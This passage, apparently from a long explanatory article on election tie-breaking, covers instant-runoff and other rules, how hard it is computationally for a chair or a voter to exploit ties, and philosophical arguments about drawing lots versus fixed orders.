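The second and third universes each split again, so every candidate wins somewhere. Something outside the method still has to choose one of them.

How officials make that choice affects the odds. If they draw lots at each tie, B wins in the first universe and half the time in the third, for a total chance of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. A's chance is 1/3 and C's is 1/6. If they find all the possible winners first and then draw once, each candidate has a chance of 1/3. Both procedures are anonymous and neutral. In the ten-voter election they give the same odds, but a single draw would at least be between A and C, the candidates with something to gain or lose. Officials could also avoid chance by comparing A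 and C head-to-head, which would elect C by 6 to 4. A's supporters would object that C lost to B by 7 to 3.

This set of winners is worth taking seriously because, as Conitzer and colleagues prove, the outcomes in the parallel universes are exactly those that arise in untied elections with almost the same mix of ballots. If the ten-voter election had a thousand times as many voters, 4,000 would rank the candidates A, B, C and 3,000 would cast each of the other two ballots. One more ballot for C would eliminate B and make C the winner, while one more for B would eliminate C and make A the winner. Removing all the tied candidates together fails this test because it would eliminate both B and C, leaving A as the only possible winner.

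The method has its own weakness when two electorates merge. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule for complete finishing orders *consistent* if, whenever two electorates share some possible orders, the rule gives exactly those shared orders when they vote together. In the six-voter example, every order is possible except C, B, A. A second group of six voters could cast the same ballots, except that the two A supporters rank C second instead of B. For this group, every order is possible except B, C, A. The two groups therefore share four possible orders. But when all 12 vote together, two voters cast each of the six possible ballots, and all six orders are possible, including C, B, A and B, C, A.

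They therefore offer a second method, which uses later rounds instead of earlier ones. Among the candidates tied for elimination, it removes the one whose removal leaves the next round's last-place candidate with the fewest votes. If that doesn't break the tie, it compares the round after, and so on. In the ten-voter election, removing C leaves B last with three votes, while removing B leaves A last with four, so C is eliminated and A wins. In the six-voter election, removing A leaves C with two votes, while removing either of the others leaves nobody below three, so A is eliminated and B wins.

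This method is consistent, uses only the ballots, and resolves both examples without drawing lots. But it removes C because B would do badly against A, which is little evidence of whether C would be a worse winner than A. Voters would probably find that reason hard to accept from a returning officer.

### The chair's problem and the meaning of NP-hard

Suppose a corrupt chair knows all the ballots and may break every tie in the count as it occurs. Mattei and colleagues point out that the chair can make a chosen candidate win exactly when that candidate wins in some universe under parallel universes tie-breaking. Finding all the possible winners is therefore the same computation as finding every candidate the chair could elect.

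That computation can be very long, but if the chair provides a list of who leaves in which round, anybody can check it by running the count once. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called *NP*, which includes thousands of practical problems in scheduling, packing and routing. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is *NP-complete*.

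Conitzer and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given candidate can win an instant-runoff election under some way of breaking the ties. Mattei and colleagues classified many other voting rules by how hard it is for a chair who breaks the ties to make a chosen candidate win.

| Rule | Where ties can arise | Chair's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, Copeland, Minimax | At the end | Easy |
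| Schulze | At the end | Easy |
| Nanson: remove everyone with a below-average Borda score, then repeat | At the end | Easy |
| Baldwin: remove the lowest Borda score, then repeat | Every round | NP-complete |
| Coombs: remove the candidate with the most last places, then repeat | Every round | NP-complete |
| Instant-runoff voting | Every round | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | Whenever victories have equal margins | NP-complete |

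Nanson's and Baldwin's rules both recalculate Borda scores after each round, and differ only in whom they eliminate. Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest score, so if two candidates share that score, somebody has to choose between them. Nanson's rule eliminates every candidate below the average score, so candidates with equal scores leave or stay together. A choice is needed only when all the remaining candidates have the same score, and the chair then just names one of them the winner. A group worried about ties in the middle of a count could therefore switch from Baldwin's rule to Nanson's with few other drawbacks.

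Mattei and colleagues show that the difficulty can arise with only two rounds. In their example, the first round uses the veto rule to keep the half of the candidates with the fewest last places, and the second elects the plurality winner. Suppose there are 20 candidates and every voter ranks the same one last. The other 19 tie with no last places, and the chair chooses which ten of them stay. There are 92,378 ways to do this. With 40 candidates, there are about 69 billion.

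A related proof shows that it can be computationally hard for a chair to break ties so that a favourite wins. The rule removes the candidate with the fewest first places a fixed number of times, then elects the plurality winner. The chair's favourite has T votes. Some rivals, the "items", have T − 2 each. The other candidates, the "sets", have three votes each and tie for elimination. Each set stands for three of the items. For every item, three voters rank all the sets containing it first and the item itself next. If the chair removes all of those sets, the three ballots pass to the item, which rises to T + 1 and beats the favourite. So the chair has to leave a small number of sets that together contain every item. Choosing such sets is a well-known NP-complete problem, and a fast method for breaking the ties would solve it.

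These are worst-case results, as Mattei and colleagues say. The proofs involve elections of any size that are built to be difficult, and NP-hardness does not establish that a contest with eight candidates is difficult. In a contest that small, a chair could try every branch by computer. Computational difficulty is therefore not a reliable protection against a dishonest official.

### How often it matters, and how long it takes

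For large electorates, a tie for elimination is about as likely as a tie in the final. Suppose n voters pick their first preferences at random among three candidates. The chance that two candidates tie for last place is close to 0.73/√n. With 1,000 voters, that is about 2.3%, compared with about 2.5% for a tie between two finalists. Both figures are probably too high for public elections. A tie for elimination also doesn't always affect who wins.

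Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking*, measured how often the way ties are broken can change the winner in PrefLib, the library of ranking data that Xia used to count ties. Under instant-runoff voting, 9.2% of the profiles had more than one possible winner. That is higher than the 1.6% of profiles that Xia found tied under Borda, as one would expect from a rule that can tie in every round. But PrefLib includes rankings of films and sports results as well as political elections, and some of its profiles have very few voters for the number of candidates, so the figure is a much better guide to committees and small surveys than to city elections.

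Wang and colleagues also built programs to find all the possible winners. For instant-runoff voting, the program starts with all the candidates and eliminates the one in last place each round, picking one when several are tied. When it reaches the end, it goes back to the latest tie and tries another choice. It saves a lot of time by remembering which groups of remaining candidates it has already seen, since what happens next depends only on who is left. Thirteen candidates, as in New York's 2021 primary, can form only 8,192 groups. The program also stops following a series of choices if every remaining candidate is already known to be a possible winner.

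They tested it on an ordinary desktop computer with 10,000 artificial elections, each with 30 voters who ranked 30 candidates at random. They kept only elections with a tie that the program could not dismiss at once. On average, the search took 0.45 seconds, finding all the winners in the first 0.18 seconds and using the rest to check that there were no more. A neural network trained to guess which branches would reveal new winners cut the time to find half the winners by 25%, but made the whole search slightly slower. A general-purpose optimisation program took about three and a half hours per election on a small sample of elections of the same size.

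On 315 real profiles with complete rankings, the search took a third of a millisecond on average and never more than 60 milliseconds, so an election office could run it before drawing any lots. If it found only one possible winner, the ties could not affect the result, and officials could publish the proof. If it found two, the public would know which two candidates could still win.

The number of candidates limits the search, because the program ran out of memory when there were more than 30. Adding voters doesn't slow the search much, and it makes ties less common. Of 136 sets of incomplete rankings from elections in PrefLib, 98.5% had 30 candidates or fewer.

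Ranked pairs is much harder. Ten candidates have 45 head-to-head contests, and at any point in the count each may be accepted in one direction, accepted in the other, or not accepted, so there are about 3 × 10²¹ conceivable positions. Wang and colleagues tested 14,875 difficult elections with ten voters and ten candidates, the largest size their computer's memory allowed. Their best program took 2.9 seconds on average. It first ran the count 200 times with random tie-breaking orders, which found most of the winners early and let it abandon more branches. Without these trial runs it took 7.7 seconds.

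Real data were easier here too, mainly because most of the profiles had no ties. The average running time was 0.018 seconds on 307 profiles with complete rankings and 1.3 seconds on 161 with incomplete ones. These averages exclude profiles with thousands of candidates and very few voters, on which the computer ran out of memory.

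## How tie-breaking changes the incentive to vote insincerely

An election office can run a program to work out who would win under each way of breaking a tie. Voters who can guess how everyone else will vote can do the same before they mark their ballots, and they may find that a dishonest ballot would get them a better result. Misstating one's preferences for this reason is called *manipulation*.

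### When a single vote matters

As Xia notes, a lone voter has no reason to vote insincerely if no single ballot can change the winner. One person's insincere vote therefore matters only when the election is tied or nearly tied, which is also when the tie-breaking rule matters.

Suppose a plurality voter prefers a to b and b to c, but a has no chance. Voting for b instead of a can help in two situations, counting only the other voters' ballots:

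| Tie-breaker | b and c are level | b is one vote behind c |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order with b above c | b wins anyway | b wins instead of c |
| Fixed order with c above b | b wins instead of c | c wins anyway |
| Equal-chance lot | b's chance rises from 50% to 100% | b's chance rises from 0% to 50% |

In a large election the two situations are about equally likely, so the expected gain from voting for b is almost the same in all three rows. So the choice of tie-breaker hardly matters for the most common kind of tactical vote. It matters much more in small committees with ranked ballots, where a voter can sometimes choose which candidates to bring into a tie.

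### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a paper of 1975, independently proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards a lie. Suppose voters rank the candidates and a resolute rule picks the winner without using chance. Then at least one of these statements is true:

- Some voter can, at some profile, get a better result by misstating their preferences.
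- One voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.
- No more than two candidates can ever win.

The theorem covers, for example, plurality or the Borda count with ties broken alphabetically.

The chair's paradox shows why changing the tie-breaking order doesn't remove the incentive to vote insincerely. The three voters' preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever candidate the tie-breaker elects, one voter ranks that candidate last. That voter can elect their second choice instead by voting for it.

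With only two candidates, majority rule gives voters no incentive to vote insincerely. A vote for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate, whether a fixed order or a coin toss breaks ties.

### A lot makes strength of preference matter

Suppose three voters use the Borda count to choose among four candidates:

- Voter 1 ranks c, b, a, d
- Voter 2 ranks d, b, a, c
- Voter 3 ranks a, b, c, d

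Candidate b wins with 6 points, ahead of a with 5, c with 4 and d with 3. But if voter 3 submits the ballot a, c, d, b, then a and c tie with 5 points each, and b and d have 4 each.

With an equal-chance lot, voter 3 can give up a certain win for b in return for a coin toss between a, their first choice, and c, their third. We can't tell from their ranking alone whether they should. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon use this kind of exchange in *Ties Matter* to argue that we also need to know how much the voter values each candidate. If a is worth 10 and c is worth 0, then b is worth 4 when the voter would be equally happy with b or with a lottery that elects a 40% of the time and c otherwise.

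A lottery between a and c is worth 5 to a voter who values a at 10 and c at 0. An insincere vote that replaces b with this lottery helps the voter if b is worth 4, but not if b is worth 6. So two people with the same ranking and the same information can have different best ballots, which never happens under a fixed tie-breaking order.

The same lie has very different effects under other tie-breakers:

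| Tie-breaker | Result of the lie | The lie pays if b is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | a wins | any amount below 10 |
| Reverse alphabetical order | c wins | no amount |
| Equal-chance lot | a or c, 50% each | less than 5 |
| Random ballot | a 67%, c 33% | less than 6.67 |
| Head-to-head contest | a wins | any amount below 10 |

The random ballot favours a because two of the three ballots, including the dishonest one, rank a above c. A voter who values b at 6 would therefore lie under a random ballot but not under an equal-chance lot.

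### Leaving the tie open

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that ties never remain, so it might not apply to a rule that can return several winners. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) considers such rules because people often can't predict how a tie will end. In 1824, for example, the US presidential election went to the House of Representatives, whose choice surprised some voters more than others. Voters who disagree about how a tie will end may also disagree about whether voting insincerely would help.

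Duggan and Schwartz therefore use a test that doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. In practice, it checks whether a lie either adds a winner the voter prefers to every honest winner, or removes the worst honest winners, so that the voter prefers even the worst remaining winner to the worst honest one. An optimist, who expects the tie to go well, would tell the first kind of lie, and a pessimist would tell the second. In the Borda example, the lie replaces b with a and c, which would please an optimist.

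They prove that no rule for three or more candidates has all of these properties:

- No lie ever passes the test.
- Every candidate is among the winners at some profile.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose first choice always wins alone.
- The rule returns a single winner if all voters submit the same ranking, or if all but one do and the exception only swaps the top two candidates.

Only the last condition limits ties, and some such limit is necessary. A rule that always declared every candidate a winner would satisfy the other three, since no ballot could change the result. With three or more voters, the last condition is very mild, and plurality and Borda both satisfy it.

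The theorem shows that leaving ties open doesn't prevent insincere voting under ordinary rules, but it is weaker evidence of how often people will vote insincerely. A lie counts as manipulation if it would benefit some voter with the given ranking, even if it wouldn't benefit the actual voter, who may value b at 6 and expect a fair draw.

### Rules that rely on chance

One rule that breaks the last condition declares every candidate with at least one first place a winner. No insincere vote meets Duggan and Schwartz's test for manipulation under this rule, but one can still help a voter if an equal-chance lot then picks one of the winners. Suppose two voters rank a first and a third ranks c first, so a and c each have a 50% chance. One of a's supporters values a at 10, b at 9 and c at 0, so the draw is worth 5 to them on average. If they put b first instead, the draw is among a, b and c, and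 its average value to them rises to 19/3, or about 6.3.

Breaking the tie by drawing a ballot instead of a name removes this incentive. If everyone votes honestly, candidate a has a 2/3 chance of winning, and a supporter of a who switches to b only moves 1/3 of the chance from their favourite to their second choice.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that use the voters' rankings to give each candidate a probability of winning. He proved that if voters can never gain by misreporting their rankings, the rule must be a lottery over rules of two types: those that ignore every ballot but one, and those that can elect only one of two particular candidates.

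Drawing one ballot and electing its first choice is a lottery over rules that each depend on a single ballot. Another method that gives voters no reason to lie draws the names of two candidates and uses the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. A coin toss can break a tie in that vote without giving anyone a reason to lie.

Gibbard calls his examples, drawing one ballot at random and drawing two candidates for a majority vote, "unattractive". In Spring Lake Park, drawing one ballot from the whole pile would have given the write-in candidates, with 13 votes out of 2,815, a combined chance of 1 in 217. Drawing two candidates can elect someone whom every voter ranks below another candidate. With at least three candidates, the only rules that never do this and never reward insincere voting are those that pick a voter by lottery and elect that voter's first choice. If the rule must also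 treat all voters equally, each has the same chance of being picked, which is the same as drawing one ballot at random.

Counting votes and then drawing lots among the leaders does not fit Gibbard's description, so it sometimes rewards insincere voting. Using a random ballot only to break ties does not fit it either, because voters can still influence who ties.

### How to find a useful lie

A voter can only tell a lie they can find. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed judging voting rules by how hard it is to compute one, assuming that the voter knows everyone else's ballot. For many rules they found a fast, *greedy* method, which fills in the ballot one place at a time and never revises an earlier choice. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon point out that it works with any fixed order. To elect a candidate p, the voter does the following:

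1. Put p first and calculate p's final score.
2. For the next place, look for a remaining candidate who could take it without beating p. A candidate above p in the fixed order must finish with a lower score than p. A candidate below p may equal p's score.
3. Put that candidate there, and repeat step 2 for the following place.
4. If the ballot is complete, it elects p. If at some point nobody fits, no ballot can elect p.

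The voter tries this for each candidate they prefer to the honest winner, starting with their favourite.

In the Borda example, voters 1 and 2 give 2 points to a, 4 to b, 3 to c and 3 to d. Voter 3 puts a first, which brings a to 5. Putting b second would bring b to 6, so voter 3 puts c second, which ties c with a at 5. If ties are broken alphabetically, a wins whether b or d goes third. If ties are broken in reverse alphabetical order, a loses every tie, so b, c and d must all stay below 5. The 2 points for second place would bring any of them to at least 5, so no ballot elects a.

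The method works because moving a candidate up a ballot never lowers their score, and the voter can calculate a candidate's final score from which candidates are ranked above them. Both conditions hold for plurality, Borda, Copeland and Minimax. With ten candidates, the voter needs at most 45 checks per target, instead of trying all 3.6 million possible ballots.

A voter needs a different method to find their best ballot when an equal-chance lot breaks ties. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon give one for all *scoring rules*, such as plurality and Borda, which award a fixed number of points for each place. They show that some best ballot either elects one candidate outright or keeps the winning score as low as possible. To get the lowest winning score, the voter ranks the candidates from fewest to most points on everyone else's ballots, placing the one they prefer higher when two are level.

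For voter 3, this gives the ranking a, c, d, b, the same insincere vote as before. The voter then adds candidates to the tie, best first, as long as each is worth more than the average value of those already in it. If b is worth 6, swapping b and d creates a three-way tie worth 5.33 on average. That is better than 5 but worse than the 6 from electing b outright, so the voter should vote honestly.

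With Copeland or Minimax, a lot makes the problem much harder, as Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind, in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, prove. (They use the name maximin for Minimax.)

| Tie-breaker | Useful lies are easy to find | Useful lies are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed order | Plurality, Borda, Copeland, Minimax | None of these four |
| Equal-chance lot | Plurality, Borda, all other scoring rules, Bucklin | Copeland, Minimax (both NP-complete) |
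| Some tie-breakers that use only the list of tied candidates | Plurality | Borda, Copeland, Minimax (all NP-hard) |

(*Bucklin's rule* counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on until someone has a majority.)

Under minimax, a candidate's score is the number of votes they get in their worst head-to-head contest. A voter's ballot adds one to that score unless it ranks one of the candidate's worst opponents above them. Moving one name can therefore change the scores of several other candidates, and when ties are broken by lot, the voter's prospects depend on which candidates tie. This makes it hard to choose the best ballot. The problem is NP-complete even for a voter who would be equally happy with anyone except the current winner, though it is easy for a voter who cares about only one candidate.

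The hardness results in the last row of the table depend on a strange tie-breaker that treats the list of tied candidates as a logic puzzle. Some names stand for conditions and others for "true" or "false" answers. If the answers satisfy all the conditions, the tie-breaker elects the liar's favourite, and otherwise it nearly always elects someone else. The liar's ballot determines which answers are in the tie, so finding a useful lie means solving the puzzle, and puzzles of this type are NP-complete. No committee would adopt such a rule. A useful lie is easy to find under a fixed order, which also uses only the list of tied candidates, so the results do not support any tie-breaker in actual use.

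Second-order Copeland is a more realistic example, since several organisations use it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding a useful insincere ballot under this rule is computationally hard. The greedy method fails because a tied candidate's total depends on the scores of the opponents they beat, which depend on how those opponents do against everybody else, so the voter can't calculate the total until the ballot is complete.

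In *Ties Matter*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) found no general connection between how hard it is to compute a useful insincere vote when a lot breaks ties and how hard it is when a random ballot does. Every scoring rule is easy to manipulate under an equal-chance lot, but some become NP-hard to manipulate under a random ballot. A candidate who joins a tie under a lot gets an equal share of the chances. Under a random ballot, the newcomer takes chances only from the tied candidates ranked below them on each ballot, so the voter can't judge a tie just by the average value of the tied candidates. Mattei and colleagues similarly found no connection between the difficulty for a voter under a lot and the difficulty for a chair who chooses how to break ties.

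Working out a useful insincere vote can still be easy when the tie is for the last of several seats. *On Manipulation in Multi-Winner Elections Based on Scoring Rules* (Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind, 2013) studies elections in which each voter approves k candidates and those with the most approvals win. Only candidates at the cut-off score, or at the nearest scores above and below it, can gain or lose a seat because of one ballot. The voter decides how many candidates to approve at each of these three levels, then approves their favourites there. This method works whether ties are broken by a fixed order or by lot.

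### Does difficulty protect an election?

In a small election, a voter can find a useful lie by trying every ranking, even when the problem is NP-hard in general, much as a corrupt chair can try every option. A laptop can check all 120 rankings of five candidates under any rule whose winner is easy to compute. The difficulty grows with the number of candidates, not voters. NP-hardness therefore doesn't protect a committee of seven choosing among five applicants, even though ties are common there and the members may know one another's preferences.

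Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, studies larger elections, using 11,215 profiles made from Netflix film ratings and 10,044 made from political elections collected by FairVote, with three to eleven candidates each. Programs tried to determine whether some group of voters could gain by lying. For profiles with at least five candidates, they settled almost every case under nearly all the rules, including several for which even finding the winner is NP-hard. The largest share of undecided cases was about 5%, for Dodgson's rule, which elects whoever needs the fewest swaps on voters' ballots to beat every rival. Copeland's rule was next, with 4% in the political elections.

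The programs had every ballot, which real insincere voters don't. In a public election, not knowing how others will vote probably protects against insincere voting much better than the difficulty of the calculation does.

### How a tie-breaker can change Copeland's vulnerability

Durand also uses a simple model to compare how vulnerable rules are to groups voting insincerely. Each voter has a particular *reference ranking* with probability θ and a completely random ranking otherwise. Each standard rule has a threshold for θ, called the *critical concentration*. As the electorate grows, the chance that some group can vote insincerely to elect someone all its members prefer to the sincere winner approaches 100% if θ is below the threshold and zero if θ is above it. A lower threshold therefore makes a rule less vulnerable in this model. With four candidates, the threshold is 0 for instant-runoff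 voting, 1/7 for Minimax and ranked pairs, 1/5 for plurality and 2/5 for Borda.

The tie-breaker makes no difference for these rules, but for Copeland with four candidates, the choice of tie-breaker can put the threshold anywhere from 0 to 1/4.

Suppose the reference ranking is a, b, c, d. In a large electorate, a beats every other candidate. Now everyone who prefers b to a ranks b first and a last. If θ is below 1/4, this is enough to make a lose to c and d. The head-to-head wins are then:

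- a beats b
- b beats c and d
- c beats d and a
- d beats a

Candidates b and c tie with two wins each. A tie-breaker that favours b rewards the lie, and the threshold is 1/4.

Durand's other tie-breaker treats a as the status quo. It elects a if a is in the tie, and otherwise prefers a tied candidate who doesn't lose to a. The liars can't make b beat a, because they already rank b above a. With an odd number of voters, b therefore wins at most two of the six pairwise contests. The other three candidates share at least four wins, so one of them has at least two, and b can at best tie. The tie-breaker then always picks someone else, which lowers the threshold to 0.

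If the number of voters is even, the insincere voters can split their ballots so that c and d tie in their pairwise contest. If such a tie gives each candidate less than one point (the usual value is half a point), c and d each finish with less than 2 points and b wins outright. The threshold is then 1/4 whatever the tie-breaker.

The model also makes the status-quo tie-breaker look better than it is, because the status quo happens to be the voters' favourite. If b were the status quo, ties would go to b, and the lie by b's supporters would work.

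### How many honest votes a lie is worth

*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* proposes another measure, *manipulation leverage*. It is the number of extra copies of their honest ballot that a voter needs, in the worst case over all profiles, to guarantee a result at least as good as their best lie would bring. Any larger number of copies must also guarantee this. With n voters and m candidates, the leverage is m − 2 for Borda, (n − 1)/2, rounded up, for plurality, and n − 1 for instant-runoff voting. With four candidates and 101 voters, the leverage is 2 for Borda, 50 for plurality and 100 for instant-runoff voting.

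If an anonymous rule lets every candidate win at some profile, any upper limit on its leverage that holds for every number of voters must be at least m − 2. Borda's figure is therefore the best possible for rules of this kind.

The measure also takes the worst case over all fixed tie-breaking orders. For a neutral rule, every order gives the same leverage, because renaming the candidates turns one order into another. But the order can still change how much a voter gains by voting insincerely at a particular profile.

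In the three-voter Borda example, suppose that ties go to b first, then a, c and d. Voter 3's lie makes a and c tie, so a wins. If voter 3 votes honestly instead, one extra honest ballot ties a and b at 8 points, and b wins. Two extra honest ballots put a ahead by 11 points to 10. The lie is worth two extra honest votes, the maximum for four candidates. If ties were broken alphabetically, a would win the 8–8 tie, and one extra ballot would be enough.

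Manipulation leverage compares results only by the voter's ranking, and its definition doesn't cover ties broken by lot. In this example, though, the ranking is enough. With equal chances, one extra honest ballot produces a lottery between a and b, while the lie produces one between a and c. Voter 3 ranks b above c, so they prefer the first lottery however much they value each candidate.

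## When an arbitrary final choice is fair

Voters can react to a tie-breaker, but their reactions don't always give a reason to choose one tied candidate over another. Feys's theorems show that when nothing in the ballots distinguishes two tied candidates, the final choice between them has to be arbitrary. An arbitrary choice can still be fair or unfair, and philosophers disagree about what makes it fair.

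### Choosing and picking

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing* from *picking*. People choose an option when they take it because they prefer it, and pick one when they take it without preferring it to the others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people may pick even in the voting booth, for example between two unfamiliar names for inspector of elections.

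Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of apparently identical sweets. You may take only one, you would rather have one than none, and you don't care which.

A tied election meets the first two conditions, since a town needs exactly one mayor and would usually rather have either candidate than nobody. It doesn't really meet the third. In New Hampshire's 970–970 tie, all 1,940 voters had a preference. Only the electorate as a whole had none, and it can't draw a name from the bowl itself.

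The person who breaks a tie may care a great deal about who wins. If a town clerk simply picked a winner, nobody could check whether the clerk was indifferent or had chosen a friend. For this reason, the political theorist Peter Stone distinguishes picking from randomizing in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014). He lists four ways to decide when reasons don't settle the matter: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. Tossing a coin is randomizing, and sending a tied presidential election to the House of Representatives is close to deferring.

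When tied candidates are indistinguishable, there is no reason to choose one over another. Letting someone pick without a reason is too easy to abuse, because that person may have a preference. The remaining option is a procedure that doesn't depend on anybody's indifference.

### The argument for a lot

The usual case for drawing lots has four premises:

1. The tied candidates have equal claims to the office.
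2. They can't share it.
3. People with equal claims to something they can't share should have equal chances of getting it.
4. A lot gives them equal chances.

The fourth depends on how officials run the draw, and a little care makes it true. The other three are more controversial.

The third owes most to the philosopher John Broome's *Selecting People Randomly* (1984) and *Fairness* (1990). For Broome, a claim is a reason to give a person something because it is owed to them, not just because doing so would do some good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally. When only one person can have the good, a chance of getting it is a partial substitute.

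Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as writing that fairness is perfect if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get "none at all". Leaving the mayor's office empty would therefore be perfectly fair to both candidates, but the town needs a mayor. Drawing lots is a compromise that fills the office and keeps as much equality as possible.

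Zimmerman, running against Adams, had no chance of winning a tie under alphabetical order but would have had an even chance in a draw. That chance matters, even though the loser doesn't become mayor under either method. But an equal chance is a poor substitute for the office, so it is worth looking for something better before drawing lots.

### Do equal totals mean equal claims?

If votes measure the strength of claims, Broome's principle also applies to elections that aren't tied. Every election would become a random ballot, with each candidate's chance of winning proportional to their votes. Before the judges added a ballot in Virginia, Simonds led Yancey by 11,608 votes to 11,607, which would have given Simonds only a 50.002% chance of the seat.

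One reply is that fairness is only one value among several, and respect for the majority outweighs it whenever there is a majority. Another is that a candidate's claim to the seat comes from the rule the state announced in advance, which gives the whole seat to the person with the most votes. On this second view, a candidate with 11,608 votes has a full claim to the seat and a rival with 11,607 has none, but two candidates with 11,608 each have equal claims.

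The second reply fits elections better, but it limits the argument for lots. If the announced rule gives a tie to the older list, that list has the stronger claim under it, and a losing candidate can't demand a coin toss. As Green, of William and Mary, says in a report reproduced on Election Law Blog, "You can't say you want new rules after the fact." The argument therefore applies when a legislature is choosing a rule, but not when a court is deciding which candidate to seat.

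It is also unclear whether the claims belong to the candidates or the voters. A public office exists for the public's benefit, so candidates aren't owed it in the way that a sick person might be owed medicine. Perhaps the claims belong to the voters, who each want their own candidate to win. When two candidates tie on ballots that name one candidate each, both views lead to an even chance. In the five-voter Borda tie, drawing lots between the candidates gives x a 50% chance, while drawing lots between the voters (a random ballot) gives x 60%. A head-to-head contest elects x outright, on the ground that the claims were never equal.

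### Could the candidates share the office?

Some offices can be divided between tied candidates. The New York Times' *How (Not) to Break an Election Tie* (2017) proposed that Yancey and Simonds each serve one year of the two-year term, with the draw deciding only who got to choose between the first and second year. It argued that a tie-breaker should leave as little as possible to luck. Broome's principle also supports this, since half the office satisfies a claim better than half a chance of all of it.

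Sharing the seat would not have divided everything at stake. The Republicans had 50 other members and the Democrats 49, so the seat decided whether the Republicans had a majority. Under the proposal, they would have had a 51–49 majority for one year, and the chamber would have been tied 50–50 for the other. If the candidates had instead held the seat together with half a vote each, the Republicans would have led 50.5 to 49.5 for the full two years. That would have treated the candidates equally, but the Democrats would have lost the even chance of a tied chamber that the draw for the whole seat gave them.

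Sharing also works badly with many candidates or with jobs that take time to learn. If the 26 people who tied for tax collector in Mountville divided a four-year term, each would serve eight weeks. A council could seat both candidates who tied for its last place, but a council of nine would then have ten members and start producing tied votes. So the second premise is false for some offices, but dividing an office often causes enough trouble that drawing lots is still better.

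### Keeping bad reasons out

Stone defends drawing lots on a different ground, that it keeps all reasons, good and bad, out of the choice. This is a serious defect when there are still good reasons to use, but an advantage when the only reasons left are bad ones, such as friendship, party loyalty or a bribe.

*On Fair Lotteries* (Stone, 2008) begins with James Watson and Francis Crick, who tossed a coin to decide whose name should come first on a paper about DNA. Because the coin decided, the order did not reflect who deserved more credit. Readers might have thought it did if either man had insisted on going first.

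Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, sets three conditions for a just allocation: efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. Fair treatment depends only on the intentions of whoever allocates the good, so on this account who wins doesn't show whether a draw was fair. If one town draws Nelson's name from a bag and another town's clerk installs a friend called Nelson, the results are the same, but only the first town has treated the candidates fairly.

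Stone's later book, *The Luck of the Draw*, adds that when there isn't enough for everyone, stronger claims should come first. Drawing lots is therefore appropriate only among the strongest claims, which supports using a sensible second criterion first. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts Stone's conditions as policy guidelines but finds them less convincing as a theory of justice.

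A fixed order also keeps bad reasons out of the decision. When two French lists tie, officials compare average ages, so their own friendships and politics play no role. Age order fails Broome's test because it gives the younger list no chance, but it does much better by Stone's because nobody who applies it needs to favour anyone.

A fixed order for breaking ties resembles a habit discussed in Ullmann-Margalit's work. According to a review of her essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup has made a second-order decision, which settles in advance how to act whenever the reasons for each option are equally strong. The habit saves time and wrongs nobody, because a can of soup has no claim to be bought. Candidates do have claims, so a fixed order in an electoral law needs a justification that the shopper's habit doesn't.

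A lot is preferable to a fixed order for two further reasons, even on Stone's account. First, somebody has to choose the order, and a legislature of older politicians might choose age out of self-interest. Second, officials know whom a fixed order favours while they are still ruling on doubtful ballots, as they did in Plouasne. If the lot is drawn after the last ruling, they don't know whom a tie will favour and so can't tell which way to cheat. A legislature could solve the first problem by choosing the order by lot before the election, but the second would remain.

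Excluding all reasons from a decision is not always desirable. Samaha observes in *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009) that deciding a case by coin toss is among the most serious kinds of judicial misconduct, although judges tolerate lotteries for military drafts and experimental welfare programmes. This is plausibly because the parties to a lawsuit are owed a judgment about whose claim is better. A judge who finds a case difficult hasn't shown that the claims are equal, whereas an election official who has counted two equal totals has already done the job that the law set.

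### What makes a rule a tie-breaker

Adam Samaha's *On Law's Tiebreakers* (2010) defines a tie-breaker as a kind of "lexically inferior decision rule". "Lexically" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Age is a tie-breaker in French elections because 515 votes beat 514 whatever the candidates' ages. If the law gave older lists a 2% bonus, age would count alongside votes and could outweigh a small lead.

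Samaha considers three kinds of information that a tie-breaker could use:

- Random variables, such as a coin toss, keep out favouritism but can't make the result better.
- Morally relevant variables, such as a candidate's need or experience, might improve it, but people will disagree about which ones count.
- Double-counted variables are ones that the first rule has already used. Using first places to break a Borda tie is an example, and gives some of the same information extra influence.

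Guidelines in many American states have suggested age, being a health worker or arriving first as possible tie-breakers when hospitals decide who gets a ventilator. In *We could use that as a tiebreaker*, Jølstad and Gustavsson ask why hospitals should use such factors only to break ties. If being a health worker is morally relevant, it seems strange to ignore it until patients are otherwise equal, and if it isn't, it shouldn't decide who gets the ventilator.

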